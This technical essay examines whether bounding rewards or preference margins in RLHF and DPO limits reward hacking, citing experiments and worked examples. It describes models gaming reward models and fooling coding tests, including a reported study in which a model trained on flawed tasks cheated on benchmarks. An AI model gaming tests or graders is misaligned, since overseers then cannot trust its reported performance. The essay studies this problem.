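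A cap on each token is easier to enforce but weakens quickly as responses get longer. If a policy can make each token at most 5% more likely, a response of 100 tokens can become 131 times as likely, and one of 300 tokens about 2.3 million times as likely. To keep a response of 1,000 tokens within a factor of 100, the average increase per token must stay below about 0.5%. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, therefore aims to limit the total divergence from a safe model over the whole sequence. It mainly uses the KL divergence, so the limit holds only on average.

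The same multiplication can happen across separate responses. Suppose harm occurs only if two responses are both bad, and the reference gives a bad response once in 1,000 attempts. If a cap of 10 applies to each response, the chance of two bad ones can rise from one in a million to one in 10,000, a factor of 100. If each bad response instead adds its own harm, the expected total harm grows at most tenfold. MIRI also lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

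### Common failures and rare successes

A cap cannot correct a reference model that already misbehaves. If the reference flatters users in 20% of its responses, a cap of 5 allows the policy to flatter them every time. A cap may also need to be very low. When DPO made Gemma refuse fewer unsafe prompts in an experiment by Razin and colleagues, responses other than refusals became only 2.3 times as common, so a guarantee that they would become at most 3 times as common would have allowed the change.

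The prompt can also make harmful responses common under the reference. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Even the safe model would probably comply, so the bound allows the other model to do the same.

We must assume something about where the reward is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that if any reward could be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The harm bound assumes that harmful responses are rare under the reference. Everitt and colleagues similarly found that quantilizing can help when far more situations have high rewards than corrupt ones.

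A cap also limits how much the probability of a rare good response can increase. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one half requires a density ratio of 500,000, or a log ratio of 13.1. A cap that allows this also allows an equally rare hack to reach a probability of one half. The essay *when to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than the human demonstrator is enough.

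A more capable reference makes the trade-off easier. If the reference already gives the correct answer 1% of the time, a cap of 50 allows the trained model to give it up to half the time, while a hack with a reference probability of one in a million cannot exceed 50 in a million.

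## Do bounds reduce reward hacking in practice?

Bounding the reward has prevented severe reward hacking in some experiments, but other bounded rewards failed completely. Developers can bound an explicit reward model's scores before reinforcement learning or build a limit on the implicit reward into the preference loss. Neither approach removes hacks that earn the same reward as an honest answer.

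### Bounding the explicit reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several bounds on the same task. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through UltraFeedback, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces a response's score r with

σ( r − r_ref ),

where r_ref is the score of a response that the reference policy wrote to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference's. A response that scores two points more than the reference's earns 0.88, and one that scores ten points more earns just under 1, so the last eight points add only 0.12. The researchers averaged over ten reference responses per prompt, but a single one worked about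 as well.

Three of the other methods use running statistics, which change as training produces new scores. Standardising subtracts the running mean from a score and divides by the running standard deviation. Min–max scaling sets the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Clipping cuts off any part of a score that lies more than one standard deviation from the running mean. The log-sigmoid method instead compares each score with a high score for the reference policy (the estimated 85th percentile), and it has a ceiling but no floor. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained policy with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, so 50% would mean no improvement:

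| Reward given to PPO | Limits | Win rate, corrected for length | Length relative to SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | None | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Standardised score | None | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Clipped score | Move with the running mean | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Log-sigmoid | Ceiling only | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Min–max | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

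Training on the unshaped score badly damaged the model. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it strung technical words together into nonsense. In a second experiment, a model trained on dialogues described Caribbean holidays at length but never gave the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user had asked for.

Averaging the weights of five reward models to make a single, more reliable one also worked. It gave a win rate of 60.7% without any bound.

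### Why one bounded reward failed

Fu and colleagues do not explain why clipping failed. A likely reason is that its limits move with the policy's scores. If the mean score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 1. If the policy then learns a hack that raises its mean score to 4, the ceiling rises to 5, and the next hack can earn more. In a separate test, a ceiling fixed at 5 did reduce hacking.

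Min–max scaling also uses running statistics, but a new record score makes every point worth less. If scores have ranged from −2 to 3, one point is worth 0.2. After a hack scores 8, one point is worth only 0.1, so the KL penalty counts for more relative to the reward. This did not protect the policy indefinitely. During a second pass through the training data, the win rate fell with min–max scaling but held steady with PAR.

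The shape of the curve also matters. A steeper sigmoid, shifted three points to the right, has the same limits as PAR but is almost flat around the scores of the starting policy. With this reward, the policy learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward.

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's success mainly to its effect on the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. The policy learns from the difference between the reward it receives and the critic's prediction. Very large rewards make the prediction harder, and a poor prediction can change the policy too much in one update. In their runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR.

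They also prove that the variance of the return, the discounted sum of future rewards, is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This limit is one million for the γ of 0.999 used in their experiments, but a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a response has a variance of at most 0.25. The measured errors therefore support their explanation better than the theorem does.

The harm bound cannot explain PAR's success. These experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.005, so with a reward between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make a response up to e^200 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If a good answer scores 0.88 and a hack scores almost 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the hack over the good answer by more than 20 billion. PAR must therefore help by changing what happens during training, since its optimal policy still strongly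 favours the hack.

Comparing PPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic, partly tests the critic explanation. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards with the group's average. On a dataset of helpful dialogues, Gemma2-9B's win rate under PPO fell to zero with the unshaped reward but stayed stable with PAR. The effect was smaller under GRPO. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B's win rate ended slightly higher with the unshaped reward (84%) than with PAR (81%).

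This fits the critic explanation, but GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If four responses score the same and a fifth scores higher, the fifth gets the same advantage whether it leads by one point or a thousand. GRPO therefore already limits the influence of extreme scores, so a bound adds less.

PAR did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the policy near its best for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less. The reward model's estimated chance of winning matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Above that, the estimates were less reliable, but PAR gives little extra reward in that range.

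### Limits on the margin

DPO has no separate score to bound, so researchers change its loss. IPO is the simplest case. If m is the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, its loss is

(m − 1)².

The best margin is 1 when every labeler prefers the same response, and 0.6 when 80% do. For unanimous pairs, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A limit of 1 can still be loose, because with β at 0.1 it lets the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one reach about 22,000 times their value under the reference model.

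A fixed target can also conflict with itself. Suppose labelers prefer B to A and C to B. IPO then puts C two points above A. If they also compare A with C and prefer C, the extra evidence should strengthen the case for C, but IPO pulls the gap down to 1.33 because it aims for a margin of 1 on that pair too. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out this problem and take the target from an explicit reward model instead. Their loss for any two responses is

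( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )²,

where m is now the implicit margin of y₁ over y₂. The explicit model's scores are finite, so the target is finite too. The pairs need no human labels, because the reward model supplies the target.

They tested this distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They varied how often the longer summary won in the training pairs, from 20% to 80%. Distillation beat DPO and IPO whenever the longer summary won in 50% of pairs or fewer. This was the harder setting because the true reward tended to favour longer summaries. A version with five reward models did best in this setting, but the researchers had trained those five on data with different length biases, so they already knew which bias to guard against.

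Distillation's gain over DPO was small on dialogues without an added bias. Distillation beat the SFT model in 65.6% of comparisons and DPO in 64.2%, and each won 48.2% of the direct comparisons between them. Distillation and IPO both limit only the margins of the pairs in the training data. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation reaches RLHF's optimum, but the proof requires training pairs that cover every possible response.

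### Keeping the policy near the data

Nguyen and colleagues make DPO's updates fade as the policy moves away from its training responses. They multiply the DPO loss on each pair by

min( z_w · z_l, ε ),

where z_w and z_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and ε is a cap on the weight. If the preferred response is as likely as before and the rejected one is a hundredth as likely, the pair's weight is 0.01. Pushing the rejected response down further then has little effect. This technique is importance sampling: the weights make a fixed dataset stand in for responses from the current policy. The cap keeps a few pairs from dominating the updates and does not limit the implicit reward itself.

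On Reddit summaries with β at 0.01, DPO over-optimised. The importance-sampled version kept improving or stayed level over two passes through the data, and its KL divergence settled at about 30. Its importance weights shrank during training, which had much the same effect as early stopping but didn't require a test set to decide when to stop.

χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, replaces β log z with β(z + log z), which limits every response's density ratio at the ideal optimum. Its results are mixed. In the summary experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, χPO was the only earlier method that resisted over-optimisation at the lowest β. On dialogues, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the dataset's preferred ones 67.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 74.0% for importance sampling. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO came first with 6.9%, against 5.8% for DPO and 6.3% for importance sampling.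 Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, report that they could not reproduce the benefits Huang and colleagues had found.

χPO's guarantee also assumes that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. Developers often use responses from other models, whose probabilities they cannot see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, introduce a method, PEPO, that does without this assumption. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each, with the loss

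−log σ( m + λ ).

The small positive number λ lets each policy settle for a narrower margin, especially on pairs with few labels. To generate text, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the policies assigns it, after a rescaling step. Leaving out that step, suppose two policies give three responses these probabilities:

| Response | First policy | Second policy | Lower of the two | PEPO |
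|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 46% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 46% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% |

If C is a bad response that won one comparison by luck, only the policy trained on that comparison favours it, and taking the minimum removes most of the advantage. The minimum affects every response, including those that nobody compared. It protects less against a bias present throughout the data, such as a general preference for long answers, because every policy learns it.

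Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. In the proof, they restrict each policy's margins to twice the highest possible true reward. They also treat prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, and the bound on PEPO's shortfall grows with the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is too large to be useful.

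In experiments on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from several other models, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. Splitting the data among too many policies lowered the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter models, because each policy had less to learn from. PEPO also generates text more slowly than DPO and does not produce a single network that developers could train further.

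### Bounded margins without a reference

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference policy from the reward. It scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token and aims for a lead of at least γ between the preferred and rejected responses. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, turn this score into a margin that always lies between −1 and 1:

( a_w − a_l ) / | a_w + a_l |,

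where a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities of the two responses. The loss is the squared distance between this margin and a target ξ, with almost no effect once the margin exceeds the target. They set ξ so that 95% or 99.9% of the training pairs start below it, depending on the dataset.

Their comparison on AlpacaEval 2 includes IPO. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length:

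| Starting model | Before training | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 40.2% | 35.9% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs from a stronger reward model | 24.0% | 51.9% | 40.6% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.0% | 20.3% | 22.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

IPO did worse than DPO in three of the four cases, so a finite target is not enough for good results. One possible reason is that IPO's loss also pulls margins back down when they exceed the target. When Fan and colleagues made the loss do this, instead of only pushing margins up to the target, the second Llama model's win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, lower than before training.

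The bounded margin in ξ-DPO does not limit drift. If the preferred and rejected responses have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1 per token, the margin is only 0.33. But if both responses are 100 tokens long, the preferred one is e^50 times as likely as the other. The margin also doesn't measure how much either probability has changed, because the formula has no reference policy. The benchmark results show that the method trains better models, but not whether quality would fall if training continued.

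Çağatan and Akgün tested reinforcement learning without a reference model. They showed that SimPO's reward follows from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or varied output. SimPO's length averaging and target margin are practical additions. They then trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using the reward model's score minus (β/|y|) log π(y|x) as the reward, where |y| is the response length.

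All three models over-optimised at a learning rate that worked well for training with a KL penalty. Lower rates stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the middle one, with 2.8 billion parameters, still ended no better than its SFT version at any size of entropy bonus tested. The smallest model did about as well without the bonus, so the bonus was not what kept it stable. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for the middle model is hard to interpret.

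If the policy starts to produce nonsense that the reference model would almost never write, the KL penalty grows and pushes the policy back towards the reference. The entropy bonus can encourage the same nonsense because it rewards responses that are unlikely under the policy itself. When the researchers reversed the sign of the bonus, the smallest model stopped over-optimising, but the mid-sized one did not improve. They suggest that SimPO avoids the problem because it trains on a fixed set of responses and has a target margin.

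### The cost in learning speed

A bound can slow learning by making good and mediocre responses earn almost the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time reinforcement learning needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance of the reward among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

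PAR gives rewards of 0.62 and 0.38 to two responses whose raw scores are half a point above and half a point below the reference's. Two responses that score five and six points above the reference are also one point apart, but their rewards are 0.993 and 0.998. If all of a policy's responses were split between the two in a pair, the reward variance would be about 3,400 times lower for the second pair than for the first, and the minimum time would be about 15 times as long, other things being equal.

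The theorem already assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so training slows because likely responses receive similar rewards, not because rewards are bounded. PAR avoids most of this slowdown at the start because the policy begins as a copy of the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest. The shifted sigmoid that Fu and colleagues tested is nearly 700 times flatter at that point, which is consistent with its slow start. Later in training, PAR's sigmoid flattens and slows further gains, whether from hacks or real improvements.

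The spread of a reward model's scores can matter more than how accurately it ranks responses. In a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, but can be fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second reward model works because it scores one good response far above the rest. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward could give better results than training on the true reward if the learned reward had more spread.

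### Pass/fail rewards

Developers teach models skills like coding with automatically graded tasks, which often use the simplest bounded reward, 1 if a response passes a check and 0 if it fails. These rewards have the same range as PAR's, but models still learn to hack them.

Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied an extreme case in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, because faulty or impossible tasks seemed to be teaching models to cheat. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on benchmarks in dozens of recorded cases. It did no worse than the regular model on safety tests that did not involve hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be led to misbehave on such requests if the prompt mentioned grading and the grader was clearly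 visible.

The study shows that hacking can develop under this kind of reward, but it did not compare bounded rewards with unbounded ones. According to the blog, John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, commented that a model can hack an automated check outright but can only flatter or game a grader that applies looser criteria.

A ceiling on reward removes the extra reward a hack earns above an honest answer. This helped in the PPO experiments, where nonsense scored higher than good writing. On a pass/fail task, a hack that passes the check earns 1, the same as an honest solution, so there is no extra reward to remove.

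Suppose the reference policy solves a coding task honestly 1% of the time, fools the tests 2% of the time and otherwise fails. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy for two different ceilings is:

| Outcome | Reference policy | Passing earns 1 | Passing earns 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1% | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Hack | 2% | 66.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure | 97% | 0.1% | 81.4% |

Hacks remain twice as common as honest solutions under both ceilings, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. The lower ceiling reduces hacking only by reducing how much the policy learns.

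When a task is impossible, only a hack can pass the check. On such a task, if passing earns a reward of 1, a reference policy that hacks once in 1,000 attempts leads to an optimal policy that hacks 96% of the time. If the check gave the hack a reward of 0 instead, training would no longer favour it, whatever the upper bound on reward.
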